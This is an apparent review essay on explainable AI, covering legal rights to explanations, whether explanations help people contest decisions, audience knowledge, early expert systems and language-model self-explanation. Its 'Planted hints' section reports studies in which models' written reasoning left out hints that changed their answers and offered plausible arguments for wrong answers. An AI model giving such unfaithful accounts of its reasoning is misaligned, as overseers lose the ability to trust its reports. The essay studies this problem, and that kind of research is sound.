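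Article 86 may have little effect for now, because the rules that classify a system as high-risk have been postponed. The amended Act also exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the postponed chapter applies, unless their design later changes significantly. Read literally, this exempts their users from Article 86 too, so a lender could keep using an existing model without owing anyone an explanation under the Act. Its customers might still be entitled to one under the GDPR. Public authorities and their suppliers have until 2 August 2030 to comply for systems intended for public use.

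BEUC wants official guidelines on what an explanation under Article 86 must contain. It thinks people should learn enough to recognise a possible breach of the law and complain to the authorities. It cites the legal scholar Margot Kaminski, who argues that what people get to see should depend on the right they want to exercise. Someone with a right to have mistakes corrected needs to see the mistakes, and someone with a right against discrimination needs to see which factors the decision used. Her argument applies the same principle as judging an explanation by its functional role.

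American credit law is more specific. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses credit must send an adverse-action notice that either states the specific principal reasons for the refusal or tells the applicant that they can request them. Saying that the applicant's score was too low isn't enough. But the lender doesn't have to say how much the applicant would need to improve to be approved, so a notice that lists "missed payments" and "too much debt" is closer to a feature attribution than to a counterfactual.

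If the lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires the lender to name the agency that supplied it and to tell the applicant that they can get a free copy and dispute mistakes in it. For someone in Aisha's position, this information would be more useful than most counterfactuals if the error was in the report and not in the bank's own files.

### Do explanations help people catch wrong decisions?

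Huang and Grote's arguments about contestation rest mainly on examples, and those of Freiesleben and colleagues rest mainly on theorems about ideal conditions. Neither paper tests whether an explanation helps people recognise when a decision about them is wrong.

Experiments on related questions can't settle this. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, explanations made denials of parole more accurate, but all 48 participants played the decision-maker, and none played a prisoner deciding whether to appeal. The explanations also came from a random number generator, so they didn't describe how a real system worked. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025) is closer, because it studies how laypeople respond to the kind of algorithmic decisions that organisations make about individuals. It tested explanations that contrast a decision with its alternatives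 and explanations that include only the most relevant information. But it mainly examines how people value explanations, and someone can value an explanation that leads them to accept a mistaken decision.

A direct test would give people a mixture of correct and incorrect refusals and record which ones they challenge. Suppose 20 out of 100 refusals are wrong, and without explanations people challenge 8 of the wrong refusals and 30 of the correct ones. If people given explanations challenge 15 wrong refusals and still only 30 correct ones, the explanations have helped them tell the two apart. If they challenge 15 wrong refusals and 56 correct ones, the explanations have mostly made them more willing to complain. More wrong refusals would be found, but reviewers would have to handle 71 complaints instead of 38. Explanations could also reduce challenges to both kinds of refusal by making every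 refusal sound reasonable, which would benefit the organisation but harm the people it had wrongly refused.

Such an experiment should include a group that receives an explanation with no content, as in the photocopier study. It should also record what happens after the complaint, because an explanation that helps someone recognise a mistake is of little use to them if they can't convince the reviewer.

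### Testing the model instead of explaining each decision

Some critics think that explaining individual decisions is the wrong approach. According to Huang and Grote, they argue that the explanations are expensive, that laypeople can't make real use of them, and that they demand more transparency than people expect from other institutions. Taylor (2024) would instead assess how models affect society. Grote and Paulo (2025) favour something like the regulation of medicines, where independent institutions establish that a product is safe and patients don't have to understand how it works. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) deny that there is a right to an explanation.

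Huang and Grote reply that these alternatives leave out people's agency, their ability to act on their own behalf. Grote is also an author of the medical proposal, so the two positions are evidently closer than they may seem. Huang and Grote's main point is that giving up individual explanations has drawbacks too, not that the benefits of such explanations outweigh their drawbacks.

The cases also show a more practical reason to keep some way of contesting individual decisions: institutional testing can miss errors that affect few people. Testing could have been better than individual explanations at finding the problem in Behm's case. An inspector with thousands of applications can measure whether a personality test screens out people with a mental illness and whether it predicts anything about their work, which a single applicant can't do. But the inspector would probably never notice the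 wrong figure in Aisha's file, because one such error has almost no effect on a model's overall accuracy. Yaojun's problem could be just as hard to find if few of the patients in the test data had thalassaemia.

A model can also pass testing even though everyone knows it will make mistakes. If a model is 95% accurate and makes 10,000 decisions, about 500 of them will be wrong. The model's overall accuracy doesn't help the people who received those decisions, who need a way to get their cases reviewed. A review doesn't always require an explanation of the model. Aisha needs to see her file, and Yaojun needs someone who will listen to his diagnosis. Counterfactuals are most useful to people like Behm and Kenji, who suspect that a particular fact counted against them and need to know whether it did.

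## What the audience already knows

How much an explanation adds depends on what its reader already knows. Yaojun had grounds for a review only because he knew about his blood disorder, which wasn't among the model's inputs. A software engineer could understand the model perfectly and still miss the problem. A reader can have three kinds of knowledge. Subject knowledge is about the field, such as medicine or lending. AI knowledge is about how models learn and go wrong. Private knowledge consists of facts about the particular case that the model never received.

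Suppose a model predicts that a patient probably has heart failure and gives the explanation "BNP +0.20, age +0.05". BNP is a hormone that the heart releases under strain. A developer knows that +0.20 describes how the model calculated its prediction, not the patient's heart, but may never have heard of BNP. A doctor knows that kidney disease can also raise BNP, but may think that lowering the hormone would lower the risk by 0.20. The patient may not understand the term or the number. A regulator can ask whether the model relies on BNP equally for men and women, but would probably need a cardiologist to say whether it should.

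Gilpin and colleagues assume that engineers and data scientists can judge a model in both technical and medical terms, which seems optimistic for those who haven't worked closely with doctors. They also point out that experts can have gaps in their own field, so a doctor who rarely orders BNP tests might need a reminder of what a high value means.

Some people may know things about the patient that aren't in the file. The patient may know the least about both medicine and AI, but may be the only person who knows that they stopped taking their heart tablets a week ago. The doctor may have noticed swollen ankles and not written it down. The developer and the regulator usually know nothing about the patient beyond what is in the file.

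### Choosing what to tell someone

*A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, 2025) starts with the listener and counts an explanation as good to the extent that it helps the listener achieve their goals. The theory is about conversations between people. Many other philosophers look for the right explanatory facts in the world and treat the listener's knowledge as a side issue.

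In the main example, a thatched house burns down during a drought. Bob, who lives nearby and also has a thatched roof, asks Alice why. He knows about the thatch and the drought but not whether either causes fires. He considers four possibilities equally likely: only thatch matters, only drought matters, a fire needs both, or either is enough. Alice knows that a fire needs both.

Bob is deciding whether to replace his roof. Replacing it scores 0 whatever the truth is. Keeping it scores 1 if thatch is harmless and −1 if it isn't. When Alice makes a statement, Bob rules out the possibilities that contradict it and works out the average score of each action over the rest. He then tends to choose the better action, but not always. The probability that he chooses action *a* after hearing message *m* is

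$$P(a \mid m) = \frac{e^{\beta E(a \mid m)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta E(a' \mid m)}}$$

Here E(a | m) is the average score of action a after message m, and β measures how reliably Bob picks the better option. When β is zero, he chooses at random, and as β grows, he gets closer to always picking the better option. Alice predicts how Bob would choose after each message she could send, then sends the one that leads to the best result. The table shows the figures for β = 1.

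| What Alice says | Possibility ruled out | Average score for keeping the roof | Chance that Bob replaces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | −0.50 | 62% |
| "Because of the thatch" | Only drought matters | −1.00 | 73% |
| "Because of the drought" | Only thatch matters | −0.33 | 58% |

Both statements are true, and each rules out one possibility, so they are equally informative about what causes fires. But only the one about thatch helps Bob decide whether to keep his roof. The one about drought makes him slightly more likely to keep it, so he would have been better off if Alice had said nothing.

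Harding and colleagues measure how good an explanation is as the listener's expected score with it minus the expected score without it. If Bob takes Alice's words at face value, the difference is +0.11 for the thatch and −0.04 for the drought. The measure resembles the behavioural value of an explanation, but it is calculated from a model of the listener rather than measured in an experiment.

The example depends on Bob being an imperfect chooser, although Harding and colleagues assume perfect choosers in most of the paper. Keeping the roof has a negative average score in every row of the table, so someone who always picked the better option would replace it whatever Alice said.

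Now suppose Alice thinks Bob may instead be deciding whether to move somewhere without droughts. Moving scores 0, and staying scores 1 if drought is harmless and −1 if it isn't. If Alice considers the two decisions equally likely, her two statements are equally useful. But if Bob already knows that drought causes fires, mentioning it leaves his chance of replacing the roof at 58%. Mentioning the thatch raises it to 73% without making him less likely to move. Alice therefore does better to cite the cause he doesn't know about. Earlier formal theories made this a rule, but here it follows from the aim of being useful.

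Often the speaker doesn't know what the listener is deciding. Harding and colleagues then assume that the listener wants to be able to change the outcome in similar situations. Suppose 10% of houses have thatched roofs and there is a drought 60% of the time. If a fire needs both, changing the roof makes a difference whenever there is a drought, 60% of the time. Changing the weather makes a difference only to thatched houses, 10% of the time, so Alice should cite the thatch. If either cause is enough, the figures are 40% for the roof and 90% for the weather, so she should cite the drought. Harding and colleagues point to experiments in which people also cite the unusual cause when both are necessary and the common one when either is enough.

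### When a known cause is worth citing

In another example, Bob arrives late to meet Alice and Charlie, and Charlie is cross. Bob knows that his lateness is one reason, but he also forgot Charlie's birthday last week. He thinks it equally likely that Charlie is cross only about the lateness and that both things were necessary to make Charlie cross. He scores 1 if he apologises for the right things and −1 if he doesn't, so without more information his expected score is 0. While Charlie is out of the room, Bob asks Alice why Charlie is cross, and she has time to name only one cause.

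Alice says, "Because you were late." Bob already knew that, but he can learn from what Alice left out. If the birthday had mattered, she would have mentioned it, because that would have been more useful to him. He can therefore conclude that Charlie is cross only about the lateness and apologise for that alone, which raises his expected score from 0 to 1.

Harding and colleagues admit that the time limit is contrived. But no explanation can list every cause, so listeners often have to interpret what a speaker leaves out. An applicant who knows about their missed payments may wonder whether their debt also counted against them. If the lender's letter mentions only the payments, the applicant may reasonably conclude that the debt did not.

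This conclusion is safe only if the writer knows all the reasons and wants to help. Harding and colleagues assume both about Alice. A lender may have a motive to leave out a reason, and a program that displays the two highest attribution scores will leave out the next one even if it is almost as high. The reader may not realise that the program selects factors this way. An explanation that lists only some of the factors should therefore be labelled as incomplete.

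### Testing for private knowledge

Guo and colleagues propose a test for whether people know relevant facts that the model's inputs leave out. They calculate the ideal decider's score with the model's inputs alone, and again with those inputs plus the decisions people made without the explanation. If the second score is higher, people's decisions contain information that the inputs don't, and the second score becomes the upper limit.

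In the biopsy example, the ideal decider scored 0.64 with the X-rays. They biopsied nobody without the sign, because only 10% of those patients had the disease. Suppose doctors order a biopsy for one in ten of the patients without the sign because of something they notice during the examination, and 70% of those they pick turn out to be ill. An ideal decider who could see the doctors' choices would biopsy these patients too and score 0.652. If the doctors had picked patients at random, only 10% of those picked would have been ill, and the score would have stayed at 0.64.

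The test can miss private knowledge. If 40% of the patients the doctors picked had been ill, their choices would still have been informative, since only 10% of patients without the sign are ill. But a biopsy is worthwhile only when the chance of illness is above 50%, so the ideal decider would have ignored the doctors' choices and the score wouldn't have changed. The test also can't detect facts that people know but don't use.

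The calculation can also raise a false alarm if researchers have grouped similar X-rays together. A doctor who sees the full image may respond to a detail that the grouping removed. The doctor's decisions would then improve the score, even though the detail was in the model's inputs.

Researchers also need many decisions with known outcomes. The method therefore works for doctors and loan officers, but not for someone like Yaojun, who has only one case and makes no decision that researchers could analyse this way. The simplest way to find out what such a person knows is to ask them.

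If the test finds private knowledge, the explanation should make clear which facts the model used. A doctor worried about a patient's swollen ankles needs to know whether the swelling was in the file. If it was, the warning already takes it into account, and raising the estimate because of it would count it twice. If it wasn't, the doctor has a good reason to depart from the model's estimate.

### Bird experts, novices and wrong explanations

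Subject knowledge should help people notice when an explanation is wrong. *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 136 people who identified birds in photographs. A preliminary test divided them into 83 experts, who averaged 84%, and 53 non-experts, who averaged 39%. Each person identified 12 birds alone and then saw an AI system's answer with an explanation. The answer was right for six birds and wrong for six.

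The explanation was either a sentence describing, for example, a yellow belly and black stripes, or the three most similar photographs from the training data. The programs that produced these explanations made real mistakes. In one case, the system correctly identified a Nashville warbler, but the three photographs it presented as similar showed three different birds.

Non-experts who started with a wrong answer were more likely to switch to the system's right answer if its explanation was correct. For the photographs, correct explanations had a coefficient of 1.02 among non-experts. The adjustment for experts was −1.04, so whether the explanation was correct made almost no difference to them. The pattern was similar for sentences, though the evidence was weaker. Experts were also better at keeping a right answer when the system was wrong.

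Morrison and colleagues called a set of three photographs "incorrect" if two showed a different species from the one the system had named. Such a set could still be faithful, because the system may really have treated those birds as similar. When the system named the wrong species, a "correct" set showed more birds of that wrong species. The coefficient of −1.40 indicates that people who saw such a set were less likely to keep their own right answer, although one sentence in the paper describes the opposite effect. An explanation that doesn't match the system's answer can therefore be a useful warning that the answer may be wrong.

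Non-experts can benefit from AI as much as experts when the guidance is good. In *Making a Bird AI Expert Work for You and Me* (2021), people who had failed to identify a bird tried again with guidance extracted from an AI system. Groups at three skill levels each corrected between 52.6% and 54.9% of their mistakes.

Wrong explanations may also have lasting effects. Baer and colleagues describe a later study in which people classified architectural styles using written explanations from an AI system. Incorrect explanations made people worse at the task, both while they had the system's help and when they worked alone afterwards. This is a particular concern for trainees, who may be using the explanations to learn the subject.

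Experts and novices may differ in more than their knowledge, which weakens comparisons between them. In *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, Ford and Keane (2022) varied the material instead. Their study of 96 participants used the same kind of explanation for handwritten numerals in a familiar script and in Kannada, an Indian script. Familiarity changed how quickly people responded, how correct they thought the system was and how helpful they found the explanations.

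### Robots that print numbers

AI knowledge doesn't necessarily make people more critical of an explanation. *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) compared 96 students from a university AI course with 83 people with no background in programming or AI. Participants imagined they were stranded on another planet and watched videos of three robots crossing a field of boulders and a river of lava to fetch food. All three robots took the same actions, and the videos showed each one both succeeding and failing.

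The robots differed only in how they described their actions. One gave reasons for its actions in ordinary language. Another just named each action, as in "I will move right." The third printed the numbers its algorithm used to compare possible actions, without showing what the numbers were or which action each belonged to. Participants ranked the robots on how understandable, intelligent and friendly they seemed, how much confidence they inspired, and whether they deserved another chance after failing.

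The robot that gave reasons did best overall, and the students and the people without an AI background didn't differ significantly in how they ranked it. They disagreed about the other two robots. People without an AI background had about twice the students' odds of giving a higher ranking to the robot that named its actions, while the students had about twice the odds of giving a higher ranking to the robot that printed numbers. The students also considered the robot that printed numbers more intelligent than the one that named its actions, and had about equal confidence in the two.

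The students had recently taken exams on reinforcement learning, the technique behind the robots, so the numbers may have looked familiar. But the students couldn't have used them to work out why a robot moved right. The robots also behaved identically, so there was no reason to have more confidence in one than another. Ehsan and colleagues found that both groups placed unwarranted faith in numbers, for different reasons, and think the AI group was more prone to it.

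The study measured impressions rather than understanding, and it used students in place of experienced developers. The other group also came from an online work platform, though the two groups were similar in age and education. Still, a developer who asks colleagues whether an explanation looks convincing may get a very different answer from the one users would give.

### Explanations that adapt to the reader

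A language model can easily rewrite an explanation for a different reader. *ExPerT* (2026) describes a system that estimates a person's expertise from the wording of their question and the way they type it. The system gives novices an answer that avoids abstraction, gives intermediate users reasoning they can apply to other cases, and gives experts a more formal account. These differences are easy to see in the paper's examples, but we can't tell from them whether each reader understands more.

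*The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026) examined explanations of film recommendations. Those written for lay readers avoided jargon, while those for people who knew about recommender systems used terms such as "collaborative filtering". But how easy the text was to read depended more on whether the prompt included information about the recommender system than on whether it specified the reader's expertise. When the prompt contained nothing about a person's tastes, the language model made up a viewing history or a favourite genre. Readers could catch this mistake because they know what they have watched, but a patient would find it harder to catch an invented medical reason.

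In *iLLuMinaTE*, Swamy, Romano and colleagues (2024) used language models to turn the output of LIME and similar tools into feedback for students on online courses. One version of the prompt told the model to choose causes that the student didn't already know, much as Harding and colleagues would recommend. The prompt contained the student's activity data and the course content but no record of what the student knew, so the model had to guess.

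In a study with 114 university students, participants preferred the rewritten explanations to the standard ones 89.5% of the time. They found some versions especially actionable, including one that focused on unusual, recent causes within the student's control. This is good evidence that people like such explanations better, but it doesn't show whether they learn more from them, particularly since participants were judging feedback on courses they had only been told they were taking.

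*Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) measured how well people learned an active learning strategy, which is a way of choosing what to examine next. In exploratory comparisons, people given explanations by language models learned no better than people who worked things out alone, even though AI judges had rated these explanations highly. Short explanations by human experts, which focused on the main rule, helped learners who had performed better at the start. The language models' explanations were better structured but wordier, and the AI judges hadn't penalised the wordiness.

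A good simplified explanation might remove the need for separate versions for novices and experts. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) tested a simplified interface for interpretability tools on 18 computer science students. Novices answered 95% of the comprehension questions correctly, intermediate users 98% and experts 100%. The study found no significant link between experience and score, but with so few participants and such high scores, it was unlikely to detect one.

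To find out whether adapting an explanation helps, researchers should test a plain version and a technical version on both novices and experts, and measure how often each group makes the right decision. Suppose novices are right 70% of the time with the plain version and 60% with the technical one, while experts are right 75% with the plain version and 85% with the technical one. Then it is worth finding out whether a reader is a novice or an expert. If the plain version works better for both groups, everyone can have it, and there is no need to monitor how people type to gauge their expertise.

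### Whose ratings count?

Technical terms in a medical explanation may impress a lay reader even when a doctor would recognise the explanation as nonsense. Herrewijnen and colleagues therefore want evaluators to take raters' expertise into account when they measure plausibility. Otherwise, the average rating can be misleading. If 80 lay readers give a medical explanation 4.5 out of 5 and 20 doctors give it 2, the average is 4.0. Reporting the two groups separately would show that the explanation mainly convinces people who can't check it.

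The doctors' low rating is a good reason to distrust the medical content. But doctors can't tell from reading an explanation whether it describes what the model did. They might approve of one that cites the tumour when the model relied on the hospital's name. A developer could discover this by experimenting with the model, but might not notice a medical error in the text. Evaluators should therefore choose raters with the expertise to judge each claim, and test faithfulness by experimenting on the model.

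Experts in the same field may also disagree. In *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education*, Swamy (2025) compared five explanation methods and found that they gave systematically different explanations for the same students and models. Expert educators thought the explanations could help them act, but didn't agree on which ones to trust.

### When simplifying makes an explanation false

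Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest that language models could translate faithful but technical explanations into everyday terms. They warn that the translation may omit information or add unsupported interpretations and made-up causes.

The refused loan shows how this can happen. The attribution scores were −0.125 for missed payments and −0.075 for debt, and the applicant's estimated chance of repayment was 0.45, against a threshold of 0.60. A language model might add 0.125 to 0.45, get 0.575 and write, "Even without the missed payments, we would have refused the loan." That is false, though it sounds like a plain-language version of the scores. With no missed payments, the lender's model would have given 0.62 and the lender would have approved the loan. An attribution score is an average, so it doesn't show what would happen if one input changed.

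Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend restricting what the language model can write, giving its output a fixed structure, and verifying it. A program could check that the text mentions only factors in the original explanation and ranks them correctly. The false sentence about the loan would pass that check, because missed payments did have the largest score. To catch it, the lender would have to rerun its model without the missed payments.

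An explanation can mislead people by leaving something out. Suppose a lender tells an applicant, "We refused your loan because of missed payments." This is true and easy to read, but if the applicant assumes that the lender would have mentioned any other important reason, they may conclude that their debt didn't matter. Adding one short sentence, "Your debt also counted against you, but less," would prevent this.

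People who need a simplified explanation are usually the least able to notice when it is wrong. The bird experts could rely on their own knowledge of birds, while the non-experts depended more on the explanation. The writer has to check a simplified version before sending it, because its readers probably can't.

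## Whether the system has the information an explanation needs

Even a reader with the right background can learn only what an explanation contains. An explanation of the lender's decision could lack something important for any of three reasons:

- The information was never in the system. Nothing in the lender's model records why the lender set the threshold at 0.60 and not 0.55.
- The information is in the system, but the explanation method can't reach it. If a language model recommended refusal because an internal pattern linked to fraud became active, LIME couldn't show the pattern, because LIME works only with inputs and outputs.
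- The method can reach the information, but the explanation leaves it out. The lender's software may have found that a different postcode would have reversed the refusal, while the letter mentions only missed payments.

These failures need different remedies. Missing information has to come from outside the system, such as from the person who chose the threshold. Information that is out of reach requires a different tool. Unreported information requires a change in what the letter includes or in the lender's incentive to leave things out. Better writing fixes none of these failures. If the system lacks the reason for the 0.60 threshold, even a fluent explanation of it would be a guess.

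### Rules without reasons

Missing information was already a problem for the expert systems of the 1970s, which applied rules that programmers had written with the help of specialists. One of them, MYCIN, advised doctors on treating infections. When it prompted a doctor for information, the doctor could ask why, and MYCIN would display in English the rule it was working on. This faithfully described what the program was doing, but it didn't explain why the rule was a good one.

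In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), William Clancey, who joined the MYCIN project in 1975, recalls being puzzled by a simple rule against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to children under seven. The rule exists because tetracycline can permanently stain developing teeth. A doctor who knows this can tell when to break the rule, such as when a child has a life-threatening infection and no other drug would work. Clancey's earlier report, *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, makes the general point that experts can depart from a rule in unusual cases because they can reason about its justification.

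Swartout (1981), in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, found this gap in the Digitalis Advisor, an MIT program that recommended doses of the heart drug digitalis. The drug strengthens the heartbeat but is poisonous in slightly larger amounts, and some conditions make patients more sensitive to it. The program produced explanations by translating its own code into English. For a patient with too much calcium in the blood, the explanation was that a "factor of reduction" had been set to 0.75. The explanations also included bookkeeping steps, such as adding a condition to a list, which were more likely to confuse a doctor than help.

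In informal trials in 1979, medical students and fellows used the program and asked questions aloud. One asked why it recommended temporarily reducing the dose. Swartout had to answer himself, explaining that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to the drug. The programmers had needed such facts to write the code, but the code could run without them, just as a cook can follow a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for.

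Programmers could have attached a written reason to each piece of code. But they might later change the code and forget to change the text. Swartout's system, XPLAIN, avoided this by writing the code from the reasons:

1. Swartout supplied medical facts, such as that high calcium, low potassium and digitalis can each lead to a dangerous heart rhythm.
2. He also supplied general principles of treatment. One was that if a condition makes a drug's harmful effects worse, a patient with that condition should get less of the drug.
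3. An automatic programmer looked for facts that fitted each principle. It found that high calcium and low potassium both fitted this one, and wrote code to check for each and reduce the dose.
4. XPLAIN kept a record of the principle and facts behind each piece of code.

When a doctor asked why the new program asked for a patient's potassium level, it used this record to reply that low potassium and digitalis can both lead to a dangerous heart rhythm, so it would reduce the dose if potassium was low. The old program had answered the equivalent question about calcium by saying only that it was checking sensitivities as a step towards starting therapy.

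Swartout notes that the part of the program that produced English sentences had hardly changed. The improvement came from the stored reasons. But the paper gives only sample explanations and doesn't test whether they helped doctors choose better doses. The samples also give a reason for reducing the dose but not for the size of the reduction.

Stored reasons can be wrong, too. In the 1970s, Clancey and his colleagues saw them as objective documentation of why a rule was correct. By 1993, Clancey saw them as a record that helps people later understand why someone wrote the rule, and improve the rule. Mueller and colleagues credit XPLAIN as one of the first systems to separate explanation from justification. Justification here means the reasons a step is sound, not whether anyone should use the system at all. They warn that a justification may aim only to persuade, for example by saying the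 country's best physicians contributed to the system.

### Facts that no model holds

Nobody writes a neural network's rules, so XPLAIN would have had no programmer's reasons to record. The closest equivalent would be a record of how people built the network: who chose the training data, what they left out, and which tests they ran.

Suppose the lender trained its model only on loans made after 2015 because the older records were on paper. This choice may have affected every weight in the model, but the weights contain no record that anyone made it. An engineer with full access to the network could perhaps work out that recent loans dominated its training, but not who made the choice, whether that person considered the 2008 financial crisis, or whether a colleague objected. Similarly, the system couldn't report the correct figure in Aisha's mortgage application because it held only a wrong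 one.

When a language model answers questions about its own development, it may be repeating information about its developer from its training data or from documents in its prompt. Another model with the same information could answer equally well. Without that information, the model may produce a plausible but invented answer. A regulator who wants to know who approved the training data should therefore ask for the record of the approval.

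Records of this kind can help even the ideal decision-maker who gains nothing from an explanation calculated from a case's features and the model's prediction. That decision-maker couldn't calculate from an application why somebody left out the older loans.

### What queries can reveal

Many explanation methods submit inputs to a model, record the outputs and summarise the pattern, without examining the model's internal workings. Rosenfeld (2021), in *Better Metrics for Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, places LIME and SHAP in this group. He argues that an explanation that doesn't capture a system's actual logic gives no basis for considering the system safe or unbiased.

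Queries alone can prove that a model has a fault, but not that it has none. For example, they could show that the company would have hired Kenji, the rejected job applicant, if he had been white, even if nobody knew anything about how the model works internally.

An investigator can even describe a very simple model completely by querying it. If a model uses only the number of missed payments, from 0 to 10, and the debt in whole thousands from $0 to $50,000, there are 11 × 51 = 561 possible applications, and a computer can try them all. But a model with 30 yes-or-no inputs has 2³⁰ possible applications, which is more than a billion. If it behaves badly for just one of them, an investigator who tries 10,000 different applications at random has less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding it, so they need some idea of where to look.

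Someone who can only query two models also can't tell them apart if they give the same output for every input but compute it differently. The difference doesn't matter to an applicant, because a higher income or a smaller debt would have the same effect on both models' outputs. It matters to an engineer who wants to change one part of a network without affecting the rest. It also matters when an investigator has tried only some inputs, because two models that have given the same outputs so far may differ on the next input.

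To study the internal route, researchers need access to the network's activity. In one technique, activation patching, they run the model on "Paris is the capital of" and again on "Rome is the capital of", and copy part of the internal activity from the Rome run into the Paris run. If the answer changes from France to Italy, the copied part carried information that affected the answer. Ordinary queries could not have shown where in the network that information was.

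Rosenfeld would instead judge whether an unreadable model is worth using by measuring how much accuracy the developer would lose with the best readable one. In his invented example, an unreadable cancer-detection system is 99.5% accurate and a readable one is 95.5% accurate, so being able to see all the reasoning means losing four percentage points of accuracy. A hospital might reject that loss, but a lender might find that it would lose almost no accuracy by using a readable model.

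### Can a language model know its own workings?

A language model's self-explanation could seem to avoid the problem of access, because the model is describing itself. Herrewijnen and colleagues present an argument from Sarkar that it doesn't. The argument can be set out as follows:

1. A language model produces a self-explanation through the same process as any other text, by predicting what comes next.
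2. This process gives the model no information about how it produced its earlier answer.
3. A statement is based on introspection only if it draws on information about the process it describes.
4. A self-explanation is therefore not based on introspection, and if it is correct, this is because the model made a good guess.

The first premise is true of ordinary models and the third is a reasonable definition, but the second doesn't follow from the first. When a typical language model writes its explanation, it can draw on its internal activity from processing the earlier text as well as on the words, so information about how it reached the answer may be available to it. Experiments are needed to find out whether it uses this information. Herrewijnen and colleagues conclude only that genuine introspection is "unlikely".

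There is still good reason to expect models to use this information badly. Models learn to explain decisions largely from text in which people explain theirs, and a person's reasons for refusing a loan don't describe a network's internal activity. Ordinary training rewards explanations that resemble human ones, and usually nobody checks them against what happened in the network.

### Planted hints

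The best-known evidence against self-explanations comes from experiments in which researchers deliberately influence a model's answer and check whether its explanation mentions the influence. In 2023, Turpin and co-authors gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions in prompts where either the user suggested a wrong answer or the correct answer to every worked example was "A". These influences lowered the models' accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points, but the explanations hardly ever mentioned the suggestion or the pattern. Instead, the models gave plausible arguments for the wrong answers.

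In 2025, Chen and co-authors at Anthropic ran similar tests on models that write out their reasoning before answering. They looked at questions where adding a hint had changed the model's answer to the one the hint suggested. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in about 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in about 39%.

These tests show that the explanations left out an important cause, but not whether the models were unable to identify it or just didn't report it. The remedy depends on which is true. If the models can identify the cause, training might get them to report it.

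In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether a small model, Qwen3-8B, could predict how a hint affected its answers. They added a hint such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions and asked the model whether removing it would change its answer, and to what. Removing the hint changed the answer in about half the cases. Before training, Qwen3-8B predicted a change only 8.6% of the time. After training on examples of correct predictions, it got the whole prediction right, including any new answer, 83.4% of the time.

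The 2025 tests found that models often failed to report using a hint. Li and colleagues overstate this result by saying that no model would ever report one. But the improvement with training is large, which suggests that a model's failure to report a hint is weak evidence of what it could learn to report.

However, Qwen3-8B may have learned from training what kind of question it tends to get wrong without a hint, rather than gaining access to its own processing. To find out whether a model has an advantage in explaining itself, researchers need to give another model the same training.

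### The privileged-access hypothesis

A person can know that they are hungry without observing their own behaviour, while everyone else has to infer it. Philosophers call this privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) proposes a strict version for language models. The model must be able to access information encoded in its internal states that an observer can't reliably recover from its input and output text alone.

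A correct self-report isn't enough to show that a system has the information an explanation needs. Researchers found that a language model could identify its own "temperature", a setting that controls how random its output is, from a sentence it had just written. Aoki and colleagues describe a later study by Song and co-authors that explains how. The model generally reported a high temperature when asked for a "crazy" sentence, whatever the setting was, and a low one when asked for a factual sentence. Another model could make the same guess from the text.

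Li and colleagues test what they call the privileged-access hypothesis, which Barez and colleagues list among the core hypotheses of interpretability research. It predicts that a model trained to explain its own computations will do so more accurately than other models trained to explain them. They put three questions to the models:

- What kinds of input activate this internal pattern?
- How would the output change if researchers replaced part of the internal activity with activity from another input?
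- How would the output change if researchers removed part of the input, such as a hint?

Li and colleagues used existing interpretability tools to produce the answers the explainer was trained to give. For the first question, they took sparse autoencoder features from the language model Llama-3.1-8B, which another tool had already labeled. They inserted each feature into the explainer's input where a word would normally go, and trained the explainer to produce the feature's label. For the other two questions, they changed the model's activity or its input, reran the model and trained the explainer to state the result.

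They then tested whether the explainers could describe a kind of pattern they hadn't trained on, the model's full activity at one point in an ordinary text, which mixes many features. Another program used each description to predict where in various texts the pattern would be active. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activity, multiplied by 100.

| Model explaining Llama-3.1-8B | Score on full activations |
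|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, all weights trained | 49.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, lighter training | 50.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, an earlier version | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the chat version | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B without training, best of five attempts | 43.3 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 38.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, a larger relative with aligned inputs | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, an unrelated model | 21.1 |
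| Llama-3.1-70B without aligned inputs | 12.6 |

The model explained itself far better than a larger relative or an unrelated model explained it. But Llama-3-8B, a different model, did almost as well, at 49.3, which a strict reading of the hypothesis doesn't predict. A better explanation is that the two models' internal patterns have similar meanings, so either model can interpret the other's. Li and colleagues also think this similarity predicts how well an explainer will do.

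The 70B model's scores support this interpretation. For "aligned inputs", the researchers first fitted a conversion that brought the small model's internal patterns closer to the form the large model uses. This raised the score from 12.6 to 33.8. Much of the large model's difficulty seems to have been in translating the small model's patterns, and a better conversion might reduce the remaining gap.

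The experiment also differs from ordinary introspection because the explainer receives the internal pattern as an input, whichever model it came from, and doesn't have to detect it while answering a question. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that, after training, the explainer is no longer quite the same model as the one it explains.

On the other two questions, they compared only Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B as explainers of Qwen3-8B. The table gives the share of predictions that were entirely correct.

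| Model explaining Qwen3-8B | Replacing internal activity | Removing a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

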